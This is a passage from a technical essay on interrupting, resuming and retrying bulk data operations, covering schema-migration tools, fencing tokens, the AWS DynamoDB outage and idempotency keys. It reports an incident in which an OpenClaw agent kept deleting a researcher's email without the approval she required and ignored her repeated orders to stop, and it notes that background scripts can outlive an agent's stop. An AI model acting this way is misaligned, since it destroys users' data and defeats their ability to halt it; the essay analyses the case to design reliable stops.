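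gh-ost can now reverse a change after the swap too. meiji163 (2025), in *Revertible Migration*, describes how it does so while keeping the writes that users have made in the meantime. gh-ost's *Reverting Migrations* sets much the same conditions as for resuming, with logs that go back to the moment of the swap.

Vitess, which spreads a MySQL database over many servers, automates more of this. Its *Recoverable, failover agnostic migrations* explains that Vitess saves its progress in the same transaction as the data it copies, so the two always match. If the main server fails, its replacement continues from the saved progress. Vitess' *Managed, Online Schema Changes* says that Vitess aborts the change if the replacement isn't ready within ten minutes.

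A large Vitess database is split into shards, each holding part of the data, and a schema change runs on each shard independently. In principle, a halt can leave some shards with the new schema and others with the old one. Vitess' *Applying, auditing, and controlling Online DDL* mentions a way to make the shards switch at nearly the same time.

Vitess' *Revertible migrations* explains that Vitess can reverse a completed change for 24 hours, but only the latest one on each table. It keeps the old table and brings it up to date from the log, which is much quicker than copying everything back. The reversal can still fail, for example if a team enlarges a number column and a user then saves a number too big for the old type. Vitess can't determine beforehand whether a reversal will work, so a team may have much less than 24 hours to reverse a change.

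gh-ost and Vitess make a single step safe to interrupt, but they don't coordinate it with the application. To split its name column with either of them, the shop would still need versions A to D.

Xata's *pgroll*, a tool for PostgreSQL databases, covers more of the sequence. It lets applications use the old and new schemas at the same time, backfills the new columns, and installs triggers, small programs that the database runs on every write. The triggers copy each change from the old column to the new ones and vice versa. Because they run in the database, they cover writes from every server, and a server running version A writes both forms without any change to its code.

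An operator can roll back a pgroll change until someone runs the command that completes it. That command removes the old schema and the columns that are no longer needed. The triggers keep `full_name` current until then, so, unlike in step 5, the old column doesn't go out of date while it still exists. Only the completing command causes irreversible loss, which makes it easy to require separate approval for that step.

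GitHub's team, however, left triggers out of gh-ost because it considered them the source of many limitations and risks in earlier tools. A trigger adds work to each write and can't pause while the application keeps writing, whereas gh-ost can fall behind for an hour and catch up from the log. For a very busy table, this difference may matter more than the convenience of having two schemas at once.

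Some people are already preparing AI agents to run these tools. *Start a migration* is an instruction file for agents that use pgroll. In its example, the agent starts the migration, has the user test the application with both schemas running, and then completes the migration. The file doesn't show how well agents do this work. I would worry most about the last step, which removes the old schema. Passing tests show that the new schema works, but they don't show whether any program still uses the old one. The agent would need to check which programs still depend on the old schema, including those that run rarely, such as a monthly report that hasn't run since the migration began.

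### What the extra steps cost

Changing the name column directly takes one schema change and one new version of the application. Staging the change takes two schema changes, three new versions and a backfill, and the team has to check every server before each step. If the shop can close for ten minutes at night, the direct change with a tested backup may well be better.

Tools that copy the whole table can need a lot of extra storage. Vitess keeps the old table for 24 hours after the change, so a 500-gigabyte table needs roughly another 500 gigabytes during the copy and for a day afterward. Adding two name columns to an existing table takes far less space.

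Writes also become slower, because the database has to store both forms. Rae and colleagues compared F1's response times during 19 schema changes, over about ten weeks, with those at other times:

| | No schema change | Schema change | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median write | 107 ms | 179 ms | +67% |
| Slowest 1% of writes, at least | 966 ms | 1,077 ms | +12% |
| Median query | 2.8 ms | 2.9 ms | +4% |

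These are logs from a working system, not a controlled experiment, so some of the difference may come from how busy F1 was at the time. Among the slower queries, response times at one threshold fell by 7% during schema changes. The rise in the median write time is too large to dismiss as an effect of load, and stopping after the dual writes have begun would prolong whatever part of the rise those writes cause.

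The drawback teams most often forget is that they may never finish the change. Xata's *Schema changes and the power of expand-contract with pgroll* describes teams that keep adding fields to avoid breaking anything and never clean up. Xata sells a remedy, but the problem is plausible, because a change that is safe to stop at every point is also easy to abandon. Once reads have switched over, the shop has what it wanted. Removing `full_name` adds no feature and carries some risk, so teams tend to put other work first.

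An abandoned migration gets more dangerous as people forget about it. Suppose someone writes a new program for importing customers a year later, finds `full_name` in the table, and fills in only that. The import works, but version C shows those customers without a name. An AI agent asked to correct a customer's surname could make the same mistake, because the columns don't show which set the application reads. Knight ran into a similar danger when its new flag started Power Peg, which had been out of use for nine years.

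The simplest protection is to schedule the old column's removal as part of the original change, with a date and a named person responsible. If the team decides to keep the column, it should at least stop new programs from writing to it.

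## How should a running operation be stopped?

Expand and contract makes it safe to stop between two steps, but the order to stop usually comes in the middle of one. Somebody then has to choose between stopping at once, which limits further changes, and letting the work continue to a tidier point, which makes it easier to tell what has changed.

### Kill the process, finish the item or finish the slice

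In the price rise example, suppose now that 20 workers (programs running side by side) each change one price at a time, and together change 50 prices a second. The order to stop arrives 6,200 items into slice 38, and all the workers halt immediately.

| Kind of stop | State that remains | Further changes |
|---|---|---:|
| Kill the workers at once | Slice 38 incomplete, with up to 20 prices unknown | Up to 20 |
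| Finish the current item | Slice 38 incomplete, with every price known | Up to 20 |
| Finish the current slice | 38 slices complete and 62 untouched | 3,800 |

Killing the workers prevents hardly any more changes than letting them finish their current items, because the shop's database will probably carry out the 20 requests it has already received. But killed workers can't record the replies. Killing them does more harm if each item needs several writes, for example to the catalogue, a search index and a marketplace, because it can leave a product with its new price in one place and its old price in the other two.

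Finishing the slice takes another 76 seconds and makes the checkpoint "slice 38 complete" true, so resuming is simple. The state remains mixed, since 620,000 prices are still old.

Both of the gentler stops can also hang. If the database never replies, a worker trying to finish its item will wait forever, so each needs a time limit, followed by a kill. Unix-like systems support this with a terminate signal, which a program can catch and use to tidy up, and a kill signal, which it can't catch. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, waits 30 seconds between the two by default.

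### How many more items will change?

Real workers don't obey immediately, and real systems have queues. A simple estimate of the overshoot, meaning the number of items that change after the order, is:

overshoot = r × t + q

Here *r* is the number of items changed per second, *t* is the delay in seconds before the workers act on the stop command, and *q* is the number of items already in flight when the command arrives. At 50 items a second, with a 30-second delay and 2,000 items in flight, the overshoot is 50 × 30 + 2,000 = 3,500 items.

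The changes also continue for longer than 30 seconds. If the service processes its queue at 50 items a second, it still has 2,000 items left when the workers stop, which take another 40 seconds. A person who counts the changed prices one minute after ordering the stop will therefore miss the last 500.

In this example, the queue matters more than the workers' reaction time. Halving *t* prevents 750 changes, while limiting the queue to 200 items prevents 1,800 and still leaves the service four seconds of queued work. The formula assumes a steady rate and that every item in flight succeeds, so it overestimates the number of changes if the service can cancel queued work.

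For an AI agent, *t* is the hardest of the three to know. A model can respond to a new message only when the harness next calls it, and the harness may wait for the current tool call to finish. If it waits for a script that changes all 623,800 remaining prices, which takes about three and a half hours, the model will not receive the order to stop until the script has changed them all.

### What happened to Summer Yue's inbox?

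In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting email belonging to Summer Yue, a Meta researcher. She had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The outcome depended on how an order reaches the agent. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot.

The screenshot shows the agent running commands to move old mail to the trash. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. One command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She finally stopped the agent by killing its processes on her Mac mini, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

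The size of the loss is less certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the figure of "hundreds of emails" to posts on X, while the AI Incident Database says only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" them. At a conference the following week, the researcher Kate Crawford said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, according to Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. Yue doesn't claim this in her own posts.

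Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation by summarising it. She wrote, in a reply that PC Gamer quotes, that the workflow had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she believed the summary had dropped her instruction to wait for approval. This is her own diagnosis, but it is plausible. It explains why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after three new messages telling it to stop.

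OpenClaw's code suggests a reason for that. At the time of the incident, the harness aborted a run only if the user sent the command "/stop" or a message consisting solely of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's messages matched. Soon afterward, the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) also list "do not do that".

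The harness therefore probably treated her orders as ordinary conversation, and the single word "stop" would probably have worked. This is an inference, because nobody has established which version she was running.

In the current version of OpenClaw, a message sent during a run reaches the model at the next "model boundary" by default, according to its documentation page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. Users can instead have each new message abort the run. Either way, an emergency stop shouldn't depend on how a model interprets a message, or on a frightened person guessing the right phrase. A button that acts directly on the harness avoids both problems. OpenClaw's web interface has one, but Yue was trying to stop the agent from her phone.

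### Correcting an agent in the middle of a task

Often a user wants to correct the work rather than end it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called InterruptBench to test how well agents handle this. The benchmark has 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request so that a detail was missing, wrong or unnecessary, then wrote a follow-up message to fix it. The researchers checked the results by hand.

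Each agent first attempted the incomplete or incorrect request without interruption. The researchers then replayed that attempt, inserted the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue from there. These are the shares of tasks that each model completed after the message, calculated from the paper's case counts:

| Model | Detail added | Detail revised | Detail retracted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
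| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

The agents did use the messages. Without the correction, no model completed more than 5% of the tasks whose original request contained an error. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message.

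One agent failed after the user changed the starting point while it was comparing walking and driving times to a university. An agent can acknowledge such a message but leave the old address in the map's "From" field, and then its answer describes the wrong journey.

It's harder to say how much damage the interruptions did, because Zou and colleagues didn't run the agents on the full, correct request from the start. Some of the failures may reflect difficult tasks. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

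The paper concludes that smaller models do worse when the message comes late, but the evidence is doubtful. The success rates for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical, site by site, at three of the four interruption points tested, and those for Qwen and Mistral are identical at the latest point, which looks like a copying error. Opus does seem to cope with late messages. It succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through.

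None of the messages in InterruptBench is an order to stop, and none invalidates work already done. A correction to a bulk operation often would invalidate finished work. If the shop's owner changes the rise from 10% to 8% during slice 38, the 376,200 prices already raised are wrong. It would be safer to halt the operation and plan a new one than to pass the correction to an agent that is still changing prices.

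### What keeps running after the agent stops

An agent with a million prices to change has good reason to write a script and run it in the background, because calling a model for each price would be slow and expensive. The script runs as a separate process, so it can continue after the agent's process ends. An OpenClaw user has to kill such background processes separately, and the documented way to do so is to ask the agent, which may not work if the agent is malfunctioning.

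Agents also start other agents. OpenClaw's stop command ends any sub-agents the current run has started, but other harnesses may not. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can detach a whole session and leave it running in the background, so closing the window may not stop the work.

Jobs waiting in a shared queue can also cause further changes, since any worker still running can pick them up. Remote services may carry out requests they have already accepted, even if they receive an urgent order to stop. For example, tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, the documentation for a motor-control library, describes a stop command that skips the queue but has no effect on a move to a fixed position once the motor has begun it.

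A reliable stop has to block the writes themselves. All the workers can check a shared stop flag immediately before each write, and an operator can clear the queue. Revoking the operation's write permission also stops forgotten scripts, though it may not stop requests that a service has already accepted. The operator should keep separate read access to find out what changed.

### Rejecting a worker that has been replaced

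Stopping an operation gets harder when one worker has taken over from another. F1 used leases to limit how long a server could rely on one schema. A coordinator can similarly lease a slice to a worker for, say, one minute at a time. If the worker crashes, it stops renewing the lease, and the coordinator gives the slice to another worker.

The danger is that the original worker may only be slow. It can check its lease, freeze for two minutes, and then send the write it had prepared, without detecting that it has been replaced. Checking more often doesn't solve this, because the worker can always freeze between the check and the write.

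A fencing token moves the check to the target. The token is a number that increases with every new lease, and each worker attaches its token to every write. The target stores the highest token it has received and rejects any write with a lower one. Suppose Worker A holds the lease on slice 38 with token 7 and freezes. Worker B takes over with token 8, and its first write raises the stored number to 8. When A recovers and sends a write with token 7, the target rejects it.

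The target has to compare the numbers and apply the write as one atomic action, or the same gap opens again. It also has to store one number for the whole slice, because with a separate number for each price, A could still change every price that B had not reached.

Fencing can also stop an operation completely. If the operator raises the stored number to 9 and gives nobody that token, the overshoot ends as soon as the target has the new number, because the target will reject every write still on its way, including those from forgotten scripts. This works only if the target checks tokens. A shop can add the check to its own database but not to another company's mail service.

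### An outdated plan at AWS

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a failure of this kind on 19 and 20 October 2025. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the automation that maintained DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. DNS records translate names into network addresses.

One program, the Planner, regularly produced new plans for the records. Three independent programs called Enactors applied the plans. Each Enactor checked once that a plan was newer than the last one applied, then worked through a list of addresses to update.

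Unusual delays put one Enactor far behind. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan everywhere and began deleting old ones. At that moment, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had passed earlier, but the result was long out of date by then. The second Enactor then deleted the old plan as part of its clean-up. Because that plan was now in use, deleting it left the address with no DNS records.

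The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so the automation couldn't repair it. Customers began to see errors at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored all the records by 2:25 a.m. AWS switched off both programs worldwide until it could fix the fault.

AWS doesn't mention fencing tokens, but the plans' successive generations could have served as tokens. Comparing the generations at the moment of each write would have prevented the old plan from being applied.

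The same outage also exposed a weakness of leases. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, used leases to manage its physical machines, and renewing those leases depended on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, the leases gradually expired. Existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB recovered, EC2 had so many leases to restore that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but they eventually cleared the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the management servers. All the leases were restored at 5:28 a.m.

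### Should a stop be orderly or immediate?

The usual argument for an orderly stop is that it leaves fewer items in an unknown state and gives workers time to save their progress. This makes sense if the budget has run out or the database needs maintenance, because there is no reason to doubt the work itself.

If the agent may be faulty, however, an orderly stop gives it more time to do damage. "Finish what you're doing" would have been the wrong order for Yue to give, because the agent was apparently running a loop to clear everything old. An orderly stop also relies on the agent to judge what counts as finished, and that judgement may be unreliable.

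In *Crash-Only Software* (2003), George Candea and Armando Fox proposed that programs have no separate shutdown procedure. Operators stop such a program by crashing it and start it by running its recovery code. Every program needs a safe way to recover from a crash anyway, because power cuts and software faults will end programs suddenly. Running the recovery code at every start also gives it regular use, whereas code kept for emergencies may fail when it is needed.

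A crash-only program keeps important state in a dedicated store outside its memory. It holds resources on leases, so a crash releases them automatically, and it sets time limits on calls to other components. Each request includes the information needed to decide whether to retry it. A bulk operation designed this way records its progress as it works rather than in a final step that a kill would skip.

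Crash-only design prevents much of the harm from stopping suddenly, but not all of it. Candea and Fox were writing about internet services whose parts could follow common rules, while an agent often writes to services that may not follow them. Even a perfect recovery can't recall an email or make a half-updated fleet safer while the operation is halted.

A team can reconcile the two positions by designing every operation to survive a kill, but still letting the current item finish when it has no reason to distrust the agent. If the team does suspect the agent, a few items in an unknown state are usually a smaller problem than another 76 seconds of writes.

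### A "safe state" in European law

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state". This requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

The 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and the later date applies to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Changing a shop's prices or tidying an inbox would not normally count as high-risk.

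The Act doesn't define a safe state. For a machine, the phrase usually suggests something physical, such as a motor at rest. It's less clear what it means for an agent that is rescoring 10,000 job applicants under new criteria and stops after 4,000. An employer who ranks the applicants at that point will be comparing scores based on different criteria, even though the software has stopped.

Article 14(4)(e) also sets no time limit and doesn't specify whether the halt must cover background scripts, queued jobs and requests other services have accepted. A button that ends only the agent's process might seem to comply, even if a script the agent started goes on to rescore the other 6,000 applicants.

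## What makes a step safe to run twice?

When an operation is stopped, the outcome of some requests is usually unknown, and whoever resumes it may have to send those requests again. Whether the repeats do damage depends mostly on how engineers designed each step beforehand.

### What the definition covers

In mathematics, a function *f* is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x. In a bulk operation, x is the state of the data and *f* is one step. Setting a price to $22 meets this condition, and raising it by 10% does not.

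A step can be idempotent without naming a final value. Deleting a record is idempotent, and so is raising every price below $5 to $5.

Whether a step counts as idempotent also depends on what the state x includes. If the shop emails a product's followers whenever someone saves its price, setting the price to $22 twice leaves the catalogue in the same state as setting it once, but followers get two emails. A second email or charge matters, while a few extra log lines rarely do.

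HTTP, the protocol for web requests, calls a method idempotent if repeating a request has the same intended effect as sending it once. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) explains that PUT and DELETE are idempotent, while POST and PATCH are not. The replies to repeated idempotent requests can still differ. For example, a second DELETE request may return "not found" because the first already deleted the record, as the sender intended. An agent that reads this reply as a failure may look for something else to delete.

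### Setting prices from a manifest

The price rise becomes idempotent if the agent calculates every new price once, before it starts, and saves the results in a manifest. The manifest is the fixed list of items to change. For a $20 product, it holds the old price and the new price of $22, and the step sets the price to $22. If the operation stops 6,200 items into slice 38, the agent can restart the slice or the whole operation, and every product still gets exactly one rise. Idempotency doesn't prevent omissions, so skipping to slice 39 would still miss 3,800 products.

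Sending a fixed price makes a step safe to run twice only if that price comes from the manifest or from another value that the operation doesn't change. Suppose that after a restart the agent reads each current price, adds 10% and sends the result. For a product already raised to $22, it sends "set the price to $24.20". That request is idempotent, but the agent has applied the increase twice.

### When a merchant has edited the price

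The definition also assumes that nothing else changes the data between the two runs. Suppose the operation raises a product's price to $22, and the merchant cuts it to $18 for a sale while the operation is paused. If the agent restarts from the first item, the price goes back to $22. With *g* as the merchant's edit, g(f(x)) = 18 but f(g(f(x))) = 22.

*Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015) shows that an ordinary network retry can undo another client's later write. One client writes the value 2, and the server saves it but crashes before replying. Another client reads the 2 and writes 3. The first client, still without a reply, repeats its write, and the value returns to 2. This breaks linearizability, the property that each operation appears to take effect exactly once, at some instant between its start and its end.

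This can happen within a few seconds, and a long halt makes it likely. If merchants edit one price in a thousand each day and the operation stays halted for three days, they will have edited about 1,100 of the 376,200 prices already raised. Restarting from the first item would overwrite all those edits.

A version check prevents this. Each record has a version number that increases with every change, and the manifest stores that number along with the price. The agent's request becomes "set the price to $22 if the version is still 7". The database compares the numbers and writes the price in one atomic action, called compare-and-set.

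The backfill of customers' names used a similar check, but compared the name itself. Comparing values is less reliable for prices. If a merchant changes a price back from $22 to $20, a retry that checks only for $20 will raise it again. With version numbers, the increase creates version 8 and the merchant's correction creates version 9, so a retry that requires version 7 fails.

A failed check shows only that the record has changed since the agent saved the manifest, so the agent has to read the record before deciding what to do. If the price is $22, an earlier attempt probably succeeded and the agent can mark the item as done. If the price is still $20, someone may have edited only the product's description, and the agent can retry with the new version number once the change history confirms this. Any other price is probably somebody's deliberate choice, so the agent should leave it alone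 and report it, unless the shop's owner decided in advance which price to keep.

Fetching the new version number after a failed check and immediately resending the request is an easy mistake to make. The second request will pass the check and overwrite the edit that the check was meant to protect. An agent that treats failed checks as obstacles could do this to thousands of items.

Version checks also work only if the service supports them. Of the 11 kinds of write in Li's simulated services, only one, an update to a ticket's status, was conditional. Version checks don't help with a step that creates something, such as a charge or an email, because there is no earlier version to compare.

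### Why the sender can't just check

Suppose an agent tries to charge a customer $50 and the request times out. The network may have lost the request or only the acknowledgement. If the agent never resends after a timeout, some charges won't happen, and if it always resends, some customers will pay twice.

Li proves that looking up the charge before resending can't always prevent a double charge. If a request is lost, the agent can complete its task only by sending another. Suppose it always does this within ten minutes. If the request is instead merely slow and will take effect after an hour, the agent sees the same thing during those ten minutes, a timeout and then no charge in the records. It therefore resends in this case too, and the customer pays twice.

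Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. If every request takes effect within Δ seconds or not at all, and the service's records lag by up to λ seconds, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds after the timeout, check, and safely resend if the charge is missing. According to Li, few services document such a limit.

Some duplicates occur without a retry. A messaging system may deliver one request twice and report success, so the agent has no reason to check for duplicates.

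### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiving service carries out the request at most once. Li proves that resending a request with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives produces exactly one effect, even if a request is late or arrives twice. The proof assumes that the service carries out at most one request per key, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped.

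The payments company Stripe describes a widely copied version in two guides, *Advanced error handling* and *Idempotent requests*. In the older and larger part of its interface, API v1, it works like this:

1. The agent's software creates a key and saves it before the first attempt. If it saved the key afterwards, a crash in between could lose it, and a restarted agent would have to make a new one. Stripe's client libraries create keys for their own automatic retries, but the application has to save any key that must survive a restart.
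2. The service looks for the key in its records. If the key is new, the service runs the request. If an earlier request with the same key is still running, the service returns a conflict error, and the sender should wait and try again with that key.
3. The service saves its response with the key. It does this only for requests that it has begun to execute, so the sender can correct a request that failed validation and resend it.
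4. If the request arrives again, the service returns the saved response without running anything. A header marks the response as a replay.
5. If the key arrives with different parameters, the service returns an error. Without this rule, a sender that reused a key for an $80 charge might receive the receipt for an earlier $50 charge and assume that the $80 had gone through.
6. The service eventually deletes the key. From then on, a repeat counts as a new request and can charge the customer again.

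Stripe suggests using a random idempotency key or one derived from an object, such as a shopping cart's number. A bulk operation could combine its own name with each product's number, so that a restarted agent can regenerate the same keys. However, outsiders may guess keys made this way. Jena and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a guessed key to retrieve another customer's saved response, and advise services to combine each key with information about the sender that only the service knows.

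Stripe also saves internal server errors, so a retry with the same key returns the same error, even though the charge may have gone through. Retrying with a new key might charge the customer twice. Stripe therefore tells the sender to look up the charge, and recommends that the sender attach its own reference to everything it creates so that it can find those items later. API v1 keys can prevent a second charge, but they don't ensure that the first one happens. Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes a newer design that runs failed work again, which comes closer to the conditions of Li's proof.

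### Keys that expire during a halt

If an operation stops at 6 p.m. on Friday and someone resumes it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the 63-hour gap is longer than many idempotency keys last. Lead Bank's *Idempotent Requests*, for example, sets their lifetime at 48 hours.

| Service | Time limit for a repeat | If the first request succeeded | If the first request failed | Safe after 63 hours? |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
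| Stripe, API v1 | 24 hours | Returns the saved response | Returns the saved error | No |
| Lead Bank | 48 hours | Returns the same response | May run it again | No |
| Stripe, API v2 | 30 days | Makes no new change | Runs the failed work again | Yes |

If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe says not to retry with the old key or a new one. The sender should check Stripe's records to find out what happened, and contact Stripe support if that fails. If a bulk operation halts on a Friday, it makes sense to settle the few requests with unknown outcomes that night, while their keys still work, even if the remaining items wait until Monday.

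### Do keys make version checks unnecessary?

Keys and version checks protect against different things. The table below gives the final price when a product starts at $20, the agent's request to raise the price times out, and the agent sends exactly the same request again.

| What happened before the retry | Raise by 10% | Set to $22 | Set to $22 with a version check | Set to $22 with a key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
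| First request never arrived | $22.00 | $22.00 | $22.00 | $22.00 |
| First request worked | $24.20 | $22.00 | $22.00 | $22.00 |
| First request worked, then the merchant set $18 | $19.80 | $22.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| First request never arrived, then the merchant set $18 | $19.80 | $22.00 | $18.00 | $22.00 |

Only the version check keeps the merchant's price in both of the last two rows. The key fails in the last row because the service has never received it and so treats the retry as new. If the service supports a key and a version check, the agent should use both. If the first request succeeded, the key makes the retry return the original success instead of a failed check that the agent has to investigate.

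### A standard still in draft

The web has no agreed standard for idempotency keys. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has had a proposal since at least July 2021, when Jena and Dalal (2021) published the first working-group version. The version by Jena and Dalal (2025) was due to expire on 18 April 2026, and Jena and colleagues did not publish the next one until 22 October 2026. That version is still a working draft and expires on 25 April 2027.

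The draft would standardise the header name Idempotency-Key, and it suggests error codes for a missing key, a key reused with different content and a request still in progress. Services would have to publish their rules, including when keys expire. At present, PayPal uses a header with another name, while Square takes the key in the request body.

The draft's most useful point for agents may be its warning that a sender can't assume a service will act on a key without knowing that service's rules. A service may ignore a header it doesn't recognise, so an agent could attach a key to every request and still create duplicates.

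### Saving the key and the change together

An idempotency key works only if the service's record of it always agrees with what the service has done. Suppose a service charges a card and then saves the key. If it crashes between those steps, it has no record of the charge, and a retry charges the card again. If it instead saves the key first and crashes before charging the card, it answers the retry as though the customer had paid.

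The record and the change therefore have to be saved together in one atomic action. Lee and colleagues built RIFL on this principle for data stores that spread data over many servers. Each request carries an identifier made up of the client's number and a sequence number. When a server completes a request, it saves a completion record, containing the identifier and the result, in the same atomic action as the change. It keeps this record with the changed data. If the data moves to another server, the record moves too, so the new server can still find it when it receives a retry.

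The extra work added 530 nanoseconds to a write that took 13.5 microseconds, or about 4%. A simpler method for a shop that controls its own database is to keep a table of used keys that doesn't allow duplicates, and to add the key and change the price in one transaction. If the key is already in the table, the transaction fails and the price stays as it was. Even "raise by 10%" is then safe to repeat for as long as the shop keeps the keys.

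Lee and colleagues also considered and rejected deleting completion records after a fixed time, as Stripe does with its keys. A client cut off for longer than that could repeat a completed request, and the system would not detect that it had run twice. RIFL instead gives each client a lease. If the lease runs out, RIFL deletes that client's records and rejects any later request under the same lease. The outcome of the client's last request may still be unknown, but the system can report the problem.

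RIFL guarantees that each request runs exactly once, but only if the client doesn't crash. A halted agent may well have crashed, so it also needs its own record of the requests it sent.

An outside service is harder to handle, because the shop can't include somebody else's mail server in its own transaction. Brooker (2014) writes that even if a queue were perfectly reliable and handed out each task exactly once, he knows of no good general solution for every side effect of the workers carrying out the tasks. He says the simplest approach that works well in practice is to make the tasks idempotent.

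### A safe pair of steps that isn't safe together

Repeating a sequence of idempotent steps can still do harm. Suppose the agent copies each product's price into a backup field before changing it:

| Step | Price | Backup |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | $20 | Empty |
| Copy the price to the backup | $20 | $20 |
| Set the price to $22 | $22 | $20 |
| Copy the price to the backup again | $22 | $22 |
| Set the price to $22 again | $22 | $22 |

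Suppose an agent backs up a product's current price and then sets a new one. Repeating either step immediately does no harm. But if the agent crashes after both steps and restarts from the backup step, it overwrites the only record of the old price with the new price. The product's price is still correct, so the error will probably go unnoticed until someone tries to roll back.

This happens because the copy reads a value that the next step changes. If two idempotent steps, f and g, can run in either order, repeating the pair is safe, because gfgf can be rearranged as ggff, which equals gf. Here the order matters. The agent can avoid the problem by filling in the backup only if it is empty, or by taking the old price from the manifest.

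A repeat run can also stop halfway. Suppose the agent hides a product, changes its price and makes it visible again. Running all three steps twice gives the right result, but if the second run stops after the first step, the product stays hidden even though its new price was already correct.

### What agents know about their tools

Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Its tool annotations, which Li used as a model for the simulated services, include hints that a tool is read-only, idempotent or destructive. The last two are separate properties. Deleting a customer is both destructive and idempotent, while sending an email is neither.

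Whoever wrote the tool declares these hints, and they don't guarantee how it behaves. If a developer marks "raise by 10%" as idempotent, a harness that relies on the hint may retry it automatically and raise the price by 21%. Even an accurate hint doesn't give a key's expiry time, for example, or indicate whether a repeated call sends another email. Li added more detail for the harness, including which fields identify a request, how to check its result, how long the result takes to appear and how to compensate for it.

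In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) argue that MCP standardises how agents find and call tools but leaves each tool to define what its calls mean. They propose that every tool that writes data should enforce keys supplied by the caller and list the fields that make up the key in its description. Those fields need to identify the operation as well as the item. If the key contained only a product's number and the size of the price rise, a service that still had this year's key would treat next year's 10% rise as a repeat of this year's.

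One advantage of a tool that rejects every write without an idempotency key is that the agent has to supply one on the first attempt. When keys are optional, the agent has little reason to think about retries until something goes wrong, and by then it may have already sent the original request without a key. Adding a key to the retry doesn't help, because the service can't match it to the original.

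## How does an interrupted operation know where to continue?

If every step is safe to repeat, restarting an interrupted operation from the beginning does no harm, but it can take a long time. A shop that changes 50 prices a second needs more than five hours to change a million, and an operation that starts over after every halt may never finish. To continue from where it stopped, the agent needs a record of what it has already done.

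### One position or one entry per item

The smallest such record is a cursor, a single value that marks the last item done. If the agent updates the products one at a time in order of ID, it can save the latest ID and later resume from the next one. A ledger takes more space because it has an entry for every item. At 100 bytes an entry, a ledger for a million prices needs about 100 megabytes. A database can easily hold that much, but it is far too large for a model's context window, so the agent has to query the ledger instead of reading it all.

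A cursor records a single position, so it works only if items finish in order. If four workers take slices 38 to 41 at the same time, the operation might halt with slices 39 and 41 complete, slice 38 at 6,200 of its 10,000 items, and slice 40 at 2,000.

| Record of progress | Items repeated on resuming | Items skipped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cursor at slice 41, the highest one complete | 0 | 11,800 |
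| Cursor at slice 37, with no gaps before it | 28,200 | 0 |
| One status per slice | 8,200 | 0 |
| One status per item | Up to 4 | 0 |

Skipping items is a worse error than repeating them, because idempotent steps only protect against repeats. A cursor at slice 37 skips nothing, but one slow slice can hold it back. If slice 38 hangs while the other workers go on to slice 90, a restart will repeat more than half a million items.

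LlamaIndex's *Writing durable workflows*, documentation for a toolkit for building agents, gives an example in which eight workers process 100 items, each with its own status, and the program stops after 60. When it restarts from its last saved snapshot, the finished items stay finished and at most eight items run again. This limit assumes the program saves a snapshot after every item. LlamaIndex also suggests saving less often in a busy run, in which case everything finished since the last snapshot runs again too. The documentation calls the repeated work "wasted compute, not wrong output". That is fair for its example, which looks up extra information about each item, but not for a program that charges customers, which could charge some of them twice.

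### Why the list has to be fixed first

A cursor marks a place in a list, so it is useful only if the list stays the same. An agent that finds its items by running a query may get a different list after a pause.

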